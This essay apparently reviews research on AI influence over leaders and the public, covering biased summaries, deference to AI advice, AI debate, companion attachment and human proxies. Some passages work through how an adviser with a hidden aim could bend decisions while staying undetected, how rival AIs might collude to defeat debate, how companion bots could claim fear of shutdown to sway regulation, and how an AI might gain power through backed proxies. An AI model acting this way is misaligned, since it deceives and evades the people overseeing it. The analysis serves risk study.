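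UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a follow-up with 70 people. Those who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. However, the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the tone drastically, for example from negative to positive. In the larger test, only about 2% of the product summaries turned a negative review into a positive one, and most of the changes were to or from neutral. The models were small or old, and the test had no human summarisers for comparison.

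*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares how often news summaries by 27 models and by people frame events through selective emphasis and omission. The models' summaries often did so more than the human ones. The rates were especially high for science and public health, subjects on which leaders depend heavily on summaries.

The best evidence that an accurate summary can shift political opinions comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Some people read Wikipedia's version and others read GPT-4o's, which was factually accurate. On related issues, readers of the AI version gave answers that were more liberal by 0.1 on a five-point scale, or 2.5 points on a scale from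 0 to 100. This effect is small compared with those of the persuasive conversations, but the model had not been told to take a side. When the researchers told it to write from a liberal perspective, the effect doubled.

Wikipedia may have its own slant, so the study shows that the two sources differ but not which is more neutral. It also tested only two short readings. If everything a minister read for years had the same slant, the effect might build up or level off after the first few weeks.

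Legislators and public bodies have had reason to check AI summaries. A report presented to an Australian parliamentary committee in 2024, cited in *LLMs are metaphor machines*, found AI summaries significantly less accurate than human ones. The AI summaries overemphasized unimportant details and sometimes invented content. The Norwegian Board of Technology found that they sometimes added interpretations and altered nuances. Newer models probably make fewer plain errors, but changes of emphasis are harder to spot than invented facts.

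AI could also influence which documents a leader sees. *AI–AI bias* reports experiments in which language models read plot summaries of two films and chose which film to recommend. They tended to choose the one whose summary another language model had written. The preference was stronger for product descriptions. If it extends to policy memos, an AI that sorts a minister's inbox would favour aides who have AI write their memos. A human chief of staff also has favourites, but colleagues usually know who they are.

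### Advice that does part of the thinking

Leaders also let human advisers do some of their thinking, as when a speechwriter works out what a policy means. The post predicts that AI will take over much more of this thinking, including the task of weighing evidence, which used to protect leaders from bad advice.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 Republicans and Democrats to act as a city's mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They drafted a budget, discussed it with an AI and then submitted a final version. They didn't know that the researchers had told some of the AIs to be liberal or conservative. Democrats who talked with the conservative AI cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal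 AI raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

The way people used the AI probably contributed to this. When participants wanted to learn about an unfamiliar political topic, about four-fifths began by asking what it was and only about 6% asked for the AI's opinion, compared with 48% when they had to set a budget. People seem to hand over more of the judgement when a task ends in a decision. The model was GPT-3.5, which was weak even by 2024 standards, so this kind of influence doesn't require a capable AI.

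But the mayors in this experiment had no real city, no staff and nobody to answer to. Fisher and colleagues also didn't test a biased human adviser, who might have shifted the budgets just as much. Their results show that an AI's bias can carry over into decisions, but not that AI is worse than human experts, whose bias can do the same according to the second premise.

If the theory is right, people should be safer when they know about the bias. In Fisher and colleagues' study, participants who noticed the bias shifted as much as those who didn't, but noticing wasn't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) avoided this problem by assigning warnings at random. Its 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most economists reject, such as that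 rent control works well or that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side, it fell by 0.86.

The warning therefore reduced the effect by 28%. Participants who got it evidently took it seriously, since they argued back more. But the AI had been told to stay truthful and was defending the view of most economists, so the warning mainly made people learn less. Participants discounted what the AI said because of a short message and a photograph, whereas a rational judge would discount it according to how biased the AI really was. Someone could discredit an honest adviser in the same way.

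### When everyone else asks the same source

A leader who doubts an expert can ask other people, but this is less protection if those people have consulted the same AI. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 10% chance that an adviser is disloyal. Five people then say the adviser is disloyal, and each would be four times as likely to say so if it were true as if it were false. If they formed their views independently, the odds of disloyalty rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, and the politician can be 99% sure. If all five are repeating what one AI told them, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the odds rise to 4:9, a probability of 31%.

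A politician who doesn't know where the five colleagues got their opinions will be far too confident, even with perfect reasoning. The analogy with human advisers seems weakest on this point, the judge's second condition, because one AI may already be helping all five with their work, which few human experts could do.

Writing assistants could cause this without anyone planning it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that answer, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they believed it. If a politician's aides and constituents use the same assistant to write their memos and letters, the politician may mistake the assistant's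 bias for public opinion.

There are already small examples of this in public life. In January 2026, readers caught Canadian New Democratic Party leadership candidate Rob Ashton (or possibly his staff) using ChatGPT to answer constituents' questions on Reddit. *LLMs are metaphor machines* recounts that in October 2025 several Norwegian newspapers printed a largely fabricated AI-generated story from the country's news agency before anyone noticed the errors. Anyone who checked the story in a second newspaper might have found it there too, though checking in several places still works if at least one has an independent source. Neither case did lasting harm, and the news agency apologised and withdrew its story.

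None of the experiments on biased assistants had a group of people use the same assistant and then advise each other, and the mayors worked alone. The calculation about the five colleagues therefore shows how misleading agreement could be, but nobody has measured how often it misleads real officials.

### Can developers control what AI says?

The commenter expected developers to restrain their AIs on the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned or conscious. The post's author agreed that developers would try, but wasn't sure they would succeed.

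Developers have had some success in making AI more truthful and neutral. *Artificial Influence* reports that training with human feedback raised GPT-4's score on a truthfulness test from about 29% to 59%. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the AI without a political instruction refused to take a side on 76% of political quiz questions, while the conservative version refused on 6% and the liberal version on none. Yet on topics that liberals usually support, even the neutral AI moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction. An AI that refuses to give its opinion can still influence people through how it explains the subject.

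One failure concerned whether AI is sentient, a question the commenter mentioned. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking with it, he became convinced that it was sentient, and he said so publicly after Google put him on leave. Google did not intend LaMDA to persuade anyone of this. Lemoine was only one person, but he was testing the system for the company that built it, so one might have expected him to be harder to persuade than most people.

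Developers can also introduce bias themselves. Shu and colleagues mention that Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. That was so blatant that the public noticed at once, but a subtler slant could last much longer. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek's answers about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province supported suppressing the parents who protested and justified restricting press coverage to prevent "unnecessary social panic". The paper warns that policymakers who rely on state-aligned models may become more willing to approve policies that violate civil liberties. The answers don't show whether the developers intended this or whether it came from the training data. *Large Means Left* found nothing distinctive about Chinese models on German politics, so a check on one subject can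 easily miss a bias on another.

Governments may also want to influence what AI advisers are allowed to say. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that President Trump has issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". If leaders have this influence, they may end up with advisers that agree with them.

Developer control is therefore a good answer to the worry that an AI will push its own aims, but only if the control works and the developers are trustworthy. If it works but the developers are not trustworthy, it moves the influence from the AI to the company. The company is in the prosecutor's position when it says whether its AIs are misaligned, because it has a great deal of money at stake in the answer. Outsiders could better judge its answers if they could see the instructions and test the models, just as the judge needs to know how the prosecutor ran the investigation.

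Controlling an AI's answers to the biggest questions would also leave its answers to smaller ones uncontrolled. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods for correcting distorted summaries and invented answers. The methods worked for some models and tasks, but none worked for all of them. In the forum story, the AI misleads the politician about one colleague without having to say anything about consciousness or alignment, and a developer would have a hard time writing a rule to prevent that.

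## Superhuman decision-making and the pull to defer

An adviser who is nearly always right can influence a leader without being eloquent. The second alternative in the threshold claim is that AI could become a major risk in this way, by making better decisions than the best human decision-makers across the matters on which a leader needs advice, even if it argues no better than an average civil servant.

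The AI's influence would grow gradually. Good advice earns trust, as the AI's warning about the infrastructure bill did in the story of the politician. When check after check finds nothing wrong, checking starts to look like a waste of effort. Leaders who keep checking also fall behind rivals who act at once. But leaders who stop working through decisions get out of practice and become worse at telling good advice from bad.

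### Seventy-five errors avoided, two decisions bent

Suppose a leader makes 500 decisions a year and gets 80% of them right, while an AI adviser would get 95% right. Alone, the leader makes 100 errors. Following the AI reduces them to 25, so deferring avoids 75 errors a year. Now suppose the AI has a hidden aim and bends two decisions a year to serve it. If each bent decision costs as much as *c* ordinary errors, deferring still pays unless

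2*c* > 75, or *c* > 37.5

So even a leader who knew that the AI cheated twice a year could reasonably keep following it, as long as each instance of cheating did less damage than 37.5 ordinary errors. A leader who only suspects cheating has less reason to stop. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is cheating, each instance would have to do more damage than 375 ordinary errors to justify stopping.

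Counting errors would not expose the AI, because even an honest AI's total varies from year to year. An honest AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes an average of 25 errors a year. If its errors are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 4.9, so any total from 15 to 35 is unremarkable. Even if the leader knew the AI's honest error rate exactly, two extra errors a year would take about 24 years to add up to two standard deviations of the cumulative total.

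The example oversimplifies by treating all ordinary errors as equally harmful. A mistaken decision to go to war can easily do more harm than 38 mistakes about road repairs, and an AI with a hidden aim would probably target the big decisions. The example also oversimplifies by assuming that somebody eventually finds out which decisions were right, and that the leader must either always or never follow the AI.

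A sensible leader might instead defer on 490 decisions and keep the ten most important. Suppose a dishonest AI would deliberately get two of those ten wrong. The leader alone would also get two wrong on average. An honest AI would get 0.5 wrong, and the dishonest one 2.4, which is the two deliberate errors plus 5% of the other eight decisions. If all errors are equally bad, keeping the ten decisions avoids 0.4 errors when the AI is dishonest and adds 1.5 when it is honest, so the leader should keep them only if at least 79% sure that the AI is dishonest. But if a deliberate error is five times as harmful as an honest one, because the AI chose it for its consequences, the threshold falls to about 15%. Whether leaders should keep the big decisions therefore depends heavily on how much worse deliberate errors would be than honest ones, and there is no track record from which to estimate that.

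### Better than whom?

In this arithmetic, the AI only has to be better than the person it advises, not superhuman. The table shows the same leader, who is right 80% of the time, with advisers of different ability that each skew two decisions a year.

| AI's honest accuracy | Errors avoided per year | Deferring stops paying if a bent decision costs more than | Years until the extra errors stand out |
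|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 10 | 5 ordinary errors | 74 |
| 85% | 25 | 12.5 | 64 |
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 95% | 75 | 37.5 | 24 |
| 99% | 95 | 47.5 | 5 |

A more accurate AI can do more damage before the leader would be better off without it. But a less accurate AI can hide its deliberately skewed decisions for longer, because it makes more unintentional errors.

A defender of the threshold claim can object that leaders don't rely on their own judgement alone. A president has economists, generals and lawyers, so deferring to an AI on everything would make sense only if it outperformed all of them. Such an AI would be superhuman at decision-making or close to it. This is a good objection for heads of government, but it is weaker for the mayor of a small town or a legislator with four staff. It is weaker still if the economists and lawyers get their own views from the same AI.

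People also defer to AI that is worse than they are. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI in the experiments almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people declined to answer 36% of questions without AI, but only 6% when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised the average confidence rating from 30 to 76. Paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one raised the share of correct answers with AI only to 17%, compared with 33% for people without AI under the same terms.

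The effect also occurred when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, with "I don't know" responses falling from 35% to 1%. Still, people had some reason to expect an AI to know about films. The researchers deliberately used a weak model, and they found that leading models often got most of these questions right.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles whose intuitive answer is usually wrong. Some people had access to a chatbot that answered some puzzles correctly and, on hidden instructions, gave confident wrong answers to others. Those who consulted it followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Those two rates average about 51%, so people did slightly better with an adviser that was wrong half the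 time than they did alone. Shaw and Nave note that deferring in this way isn't inherently irrational.

In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. So an adviser that only appears competent loses some of its influence when people can see its mistakes. Leaders often can't see them, because a crisis may come ten years after someone loosens the rules for banks, and economists will then disagree about the cause.

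An adviser therefore only has to seem capable for people to defer to it at first. If its mistakes come to light quickly, it probably has to make better decisions than the person it advises to keep its influence. Only leaders with both excellent human advisers and quick feedback would be safe from all AI that is less than superhuman, and few leaders have both.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice).

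Reliable systems make over-reliance more likely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking a reliable system rarely turns up an error. If an AI is right 95% of the time, one check in 20 finds a mistake, and at 99% it is one in 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help and were less likely to correct its mistakes if doing so took extra work, or if they already had a favourable attitude to AI.

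A language model also gives people few clues about when to be careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that it gives advice on very different subjects in the same voice. A human economist who starts talking about vaccines may sound less sure or suggest calling a doctor. An AI that has earned a minister's trust on budgets may sound just as authoritative on epidemics, even though it hasn't earned trust on that subject.

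Soldiers may be less inclined to over-trust AI than one might fear. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify a target, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than similar members of the public in nine countries. But rejecting correct advice can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who in 1988 overrode a combat system that had correctly identified an Iranian airliner, and shot it down.

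West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain their better judgement, but they also differ from the public in other ways. The task was a single brief exercise, so the cadets had no chance to come to trust the algorithm over months of good advice, as the politician came to trust the assistant.

Competition adds to the pressure to defer to AI. Kahn and colleagues report that American units using an AI system called Maven needed only twenty people to choose targets about as well as a unit with more than two thousand support staff did during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A commander who spent an hour checking each recommendation would lose most of that advantage. Traders face similar pressure. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict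 the future*, hedge funds are among the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and a co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on a prediction market. However, one exceptional result is little evidence of how well the average user does.

According to the forum post about the politician, the same would happen in government, where people who distrust very capable AI would lose out to those who trust it. This seems right for war and trading, but less so for most lawmaking. A minister who takes a week to think about a pensions bill loses very little, and some voters may approve of the delay.

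### Losing the practice needed to judge

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, explains how people gradually lose a skill by delegating it, even though each act of delegation may be reasonable and efficient. Suppose that the leader in the worked example has deferred for years and would now be right only 75% of the time without help. Deferring then avoids 100 errors a year instead of 75, so the leader has more reason to defer even though the AI hasn't improved. Each bent decision can now do as much harm as 50 ordinary errors before deferring stops being worthwhile.

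Experiments have found small losses in unaided performance after very brief use of AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people practised fractions with or without GPT-5 and then solved three problems alone. In the better controlled experiment, those who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, and the others solved 77%. An earlier version found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding participants may have kept more weak ones in the AI group.

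How people used the AI seems to have mattered. Those who mostly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed from the start. The test also came right after about ten minutes of help, so the drop may reflect a temporary loss of effort more than a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues' first experiment is consistent with this, since people who had used AI were also more likely to skip problems.

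The best-known evidence on experts comes from a colonoscopy study. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the study covered only nineteen doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that two other measures of detection did not fall significantly. The result is a warning sign, but it is far from proof that AI made the doctors worse.

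For leaders, skill at judging advice matters more than skill at doing the work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked claims with an AI's help over several weeks. The AI helped while they were using it, but their accuracy on new claims right after using it fell from week to week. The paper also mentions other research that found no later loss of skill, and a mathematics tutor whose more guarded help largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI had caused.

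Loss of skill doesn't seem inevitable. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help did worse once the help was removed, but their later performance depended more on how much independent reasoning they had kept up than on how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less over to AI when feedback made them think about how they used it. Leaders could apply both findings by writing down a decision before reading the AI's recommendation, but those with fast-moving rivals don't have time to do this.

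### How good is AI's judgement now?

Forecasting is the clearest test because events show who was right, and AI has improved at it very quickly. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI, but projected that AI might pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

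The claim of parity has critics. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined questions for which forecasters received the current prediction-market price. By August, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten that price, so an AI could do well on those questions largely by copying it. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, considers AI close to skilled humans but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

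Leaders also need conditional forecasts, which are harder to make. "Will crime rise if we hire fewer police?" is a more useful question than "Will crime rise next year?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, about a year earlier, the institute tested AI on conditional questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the post thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these.

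Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments may hire more police when they expect more crime, so crime could well be higher in years when they hire more. A leader who concluded that hiring police causes crime would be making a serious mistake. Choosing a policy requires knowing what it would cause, and the results on ForecastBench don't show that AI can predict this.

AI has done well at picking business ventures. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well language models and people could predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, while the fundraising was still under way. The human forecasters were 346 managers and three investors with business degrees. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with roughly 60% for the best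 human. Teams that combined human and AI judgements did no better than the best model alone.

Thirty projects is a small sample, and the researchers learned which model was best only afterwards. Predicting which project will attract money is also much easier than running it. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which leading models wrote coherent business strategies but struggled to adapt when circumstances changed or competitors responded. Those tests mostly lacked the conflicting roles and unequal access to information of a real organisation.

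AI has not been shown to be superhuman at decision-making in the sense the threshold claim requires. It is about as good as the best people at ordinary forecasts, better than typical managers at one kind of investment choice, and unproven at choosing policies. But for many officials, it is already a better forecaster than anyone they could ask. The Straits Times reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government. If human input adds nothing to the accuracy of the best model, as Csaszar and colleagues found, the remaining reason to keep a person involved is that its output might be deceptive or answer the wrong question. Officials will find that reason harder to defend in a budget meeting than a gain in accuracy.

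### Two AI advisers who disagree

A leader who can't check an AI's advice could have another AI argue against that advice. In research on AI debate, two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers hope the judge can spot a lie more easily when the opposing system points it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what people believed before a debate to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, so they were still wrong more than two times in five after the debate. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 51% to 58%, could easily be due to chance.

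*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with advice from a single AI, using claims about COVID-19 on which people already had strong opinions. After debates, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. A leader seeing these figures might want to let an AI judge the debate too, which would bring back the original problem of deferring to AI.

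Debate should favour the truth if honest advisers argue better than dishonest ones. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support for this, but it used subjective questions, so it can't show that the better arguments were true. If both AIs share a mistaken belief, the one defending the truth will probably argue less well. Their confidence doesn't show which side is right either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models were overconfident even when they debated copies of themselves and so had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

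Opposing advisers can fail in other ways:

- **Collusion.** The rival may share the first AI's aims, or gain by keeping quiet. Two copies of one model are an obvious risk, but the author of the forum post thinks that AIs with different goals might also cooperate.
- **Missing access.** The rival can't expose a fabricated report if it never sees the report or the data behind it.
- **A judge who cannot follow.** If the argument turns on mathematics or on an unfamiliar technology, the leader may simply side with the adviser who has been right more often.

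Suppose the rival has an 80% chance of not colluding, an 80% chance of having the evidence it needs for a given decision, and an 80% chance of then being believed by the leader. The rival will stop about half of the bent decisions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), so roughly one a year still gets through. But the chance of exposing the AI at least once in the first year is about 70%, even if a rival that colludes does so on every decision. Exposing the AI by counting its errors would take decades. Debate may therefore be more useful for catching a dishonest adviser than for preventing any particular bad decision.

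Debating every decision would be a mistake. If the leader wrongly rejected even 5% of the AI's honest recommendations, that would mean losing about 25 of them each year to stop one dishonest one. It makes more sense to debate the most important decisions and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because the leader may not recognise an important decision at the time. The politician in the forum story had no particular reason to single out the accusation against the adviser from the other surprising but true things the AI had said.

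### Persuasion, or the problem of trustworthy advisers?

The post used "persuasion" for everything that leads a politician to a false belief, including earned trust and control over information. One commenter found the word odd for leaders' temptation to defer to AI. The commenter preferred to talk about making trustworthy AI advisers on policy and strategy, which people could mostly defer to once events moved too fast for them to follow.

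Even a one-line recommendation counts as persuasion if the term is defined broadly. The commenter's objection is still useful, because people may take different precautions depending on whether they call the risk persuasion or decision-making. Someone who worries about persuasion will study how an AI talks, measure how far it shifts opinions, train it not to flatter or pressure people, and warn users about its tricks. An AI that gives only two plain sentences of bad advice a year would get past all of these precautions.

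Someone who wants trustworthy advisers will ask whether the AI is honest in the rare cases where it would gain from lying, whether a rival can inspect its evidence, and whether the leader could still manage without it. The two approaches also differ on what counts as success. Under the first, a leader deferring to AI on nearly everything is a sign of failure, while under the second it may be the goal, provided that the AI deserves such deference. People who fear the loss of human skill will be uncomfortable with that goal even if the adviser is perfectly honest.

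The commenter's name also doesn't cover voters who receive messages they never asked for, or an AI that charms its way into the adviser's job. It leaves open whom the AI should be loyal to, since an AI that a foreign government controls may be trustworthy from that government's point of view. But it fits the politician's case better. Even if a developer had removed every rhetorical skill from that assistant, the politician would probably still have believed what it said about the adviser, because it had been right about the infrastructure bill.

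## Lesser abilities that might be enough

An AI can influence people without being unusually good at arguing or making decisions. Some people grow attached to a chatbot because it is pleasant company. A few might work on an AI's behalf in business or politics. Societies might also change slowly as companies, governments and movements use ordinary persuasive tools for years. If any of this led to major harm while AI was still worse than the best humans at both persuasion and decision-making, the threshold claim would be false.

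### Attachment to a chatbot

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes described a "companion bot" that she would count as moderately good at persuasion. After some months, about half of the people offered one would have an emotional bond with it. It would affect their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controlled it could choose the opinions. Many people have a partner like that, so this level of persuasion is within ordinary human ability. To harm a society, such bots would also need a great many users, and someone would have to make them all push opinions in the same direction.

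Many people already use AI for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT, and at most 5% used an app designed for companionship. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship. Estimates for American teenagers depend heavily on the question asked. In one survey, 13% used AI for emotional support, and in another, 52% regularly used it for companionship.

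Kirk and colleagues then tested whether a warmer AI makes people more attached. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized model from 2024, using a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed experiences of its own and tried to befriend the user. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

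In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. But attachment to the warm versions grew. People who had them felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The month of conversations did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

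Attachment therefore doesn't require advanced AI. Enjoyment and attachment were highest with moderately warm versions. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional topics relied on the AI 8.6 points more than those who discussed government policy, while a warmer personality added only 2.7 points. An assistant that people consult about their troubles may gain influence over them even if nobody designed it as a companion.

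Users of AI companions describe much stronger ties than the trial produced. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions claimed to need them and made love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant felt sad about confiding in an AI because there seemed to be no one else to talk to. These accounts show what dependence can be like, but not how common it is.

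### Chatbots and delusions

In the worst cases, long conversations with a chatbot leave people convinced of something outlandish. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 such cases. Serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

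Moore and colleagues obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, 391,562 messages in all. They had a language model label the messages and checked a sample by hand. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Chatbots flattered or agreed too readily in more than 80% of theirs and wrongly presented themselves as sentient in 21%. When users revealed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

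Flattery can mislead someone who reasons fairly well, even if no single reply is persuasive. Suppose a man thinks there is one chance in a thousand that he has made a great discovery in physics. He asks a chatbot about it repeatedly, and assumes that it is twice as likely to agree with him if the discovery is real. Each agreeable reply doubles his odds, so after 15 of them he is 97% sure. His mistake is to treat each reply as new evidence, when the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not the discovery was real.

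*DelusionEval* (2026) tested how current chatbots continued conversations taken from the histories of 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The chatbots still showed the behaviours associated with such spirals.

None of these numbers gives the rate at which chatbots make people delusional. Companion services alone have hundreds of millions of users, so 300 cases would be about one per million users, or fewer, but the project can only count the cases that reach it. Moore and colleagues also mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, though some of them might have become ill without one. Many of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied came from a support group, so their logs can't be used to estimate how often the same flattery does no lasting harm.

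### From a vulnerable minority to a society

Even if the true number of cases were a thousand times higher, the harm would not automatically become political, because delusions differ from person to person. One of the 19 users came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide, and another tried to found a church. People who believe such different things will not vote together or form a movement.

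One possible exception is that attached users could come to share at least one political cause, which is protecting the AI. Chatbots in these logs often claimed to be sentient, and tended to do so close to expressions of love or friendship. Four weeks of conversation in Kirk and colleagues' trial also shifted people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious. Barnes imagined companies threatened with regulation using companion bots to win public sympathy, with each bot telling its user that it was afraid of being modified or shut down. When she wrote this, some users of the companion app Replika were already advising others to close the app when they weren't using it, because their Replika had said it suffered when left alone. The campaign Barnes imagined could defeat a safety law without any good arguments. Whether that would be harmful depends partly on whether AI systems can suffer, which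 remains unsettled.

Attachment could also affect a whole society by swinging a close election. If 8% of voters confided in an AI every week, and it switched the votes of 1 in 25 of them, that would be 0.32% of the electorate. This could reverse a margin of half a percentage point, because each vote switched from one leading candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. An AI that isn't superhuman could therefore meet the lowest yardstick for a major risk, but only if nearly all these people used systems that leaned the same way.

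The best reason for doubt is that people's attachment to an AI is only weak evidence that it can change their opinions on other subjects. People love parents and spouses whose politics they reject. The 1 in 25 figure comes from conversations in which an AI argued for a candidate, and a companion that did so every day might annoy its user. One reader of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* believes that persuasion by an AI could work like falling in love. The AI would pick a topic, and three months later the user would have strong feelings about it that logic couldn't change. A three-month trial could test this by giving half the participants a companion with a political opinion and the other half a companion without one.

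### Human proxies

Influence over a few powerful people could do harm even if most of the population ignored AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that seeks power by backing a number of ambitious people and concentrating on those who make progress. The paper suggests that the AI could start with children, as religions have done, if adults proved too hard to recruit. A dictator who owed his position to the AI could then build whatever it needed. The paper points out that Stalin's subjects built him an atomic bomb, and predicts that AI surveillance will make future dictators' orders easier to enforce.

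A simple model shows what a portfolio can do. Suppose that 10,000 equally promising people want to rule a country and exactly one will succeed. If the AI backs *b* of them and multiplies the odds of each by *k*, the chance that one of its proxies wins is

*bk* / (*bk* + 10,000 − *b*)

| Proxies backed | AI's help makes no difference | AI's help doubles a proxy's odds | AI's help multiplies a proxy's odds by ten |
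|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 18% | 53% |

For an AI, backing 1,000 people with useless help works about as well as backing 100 people with superb help. It can therefore make up for a lack of skill by backing more people, which counts against the threshold claim. But an AI whose help is useless has no leverage over the winner, so it gains nothing from the 10% in the table. And if rival candidates have equally good assistants, the AI's help is no longer an advantage.

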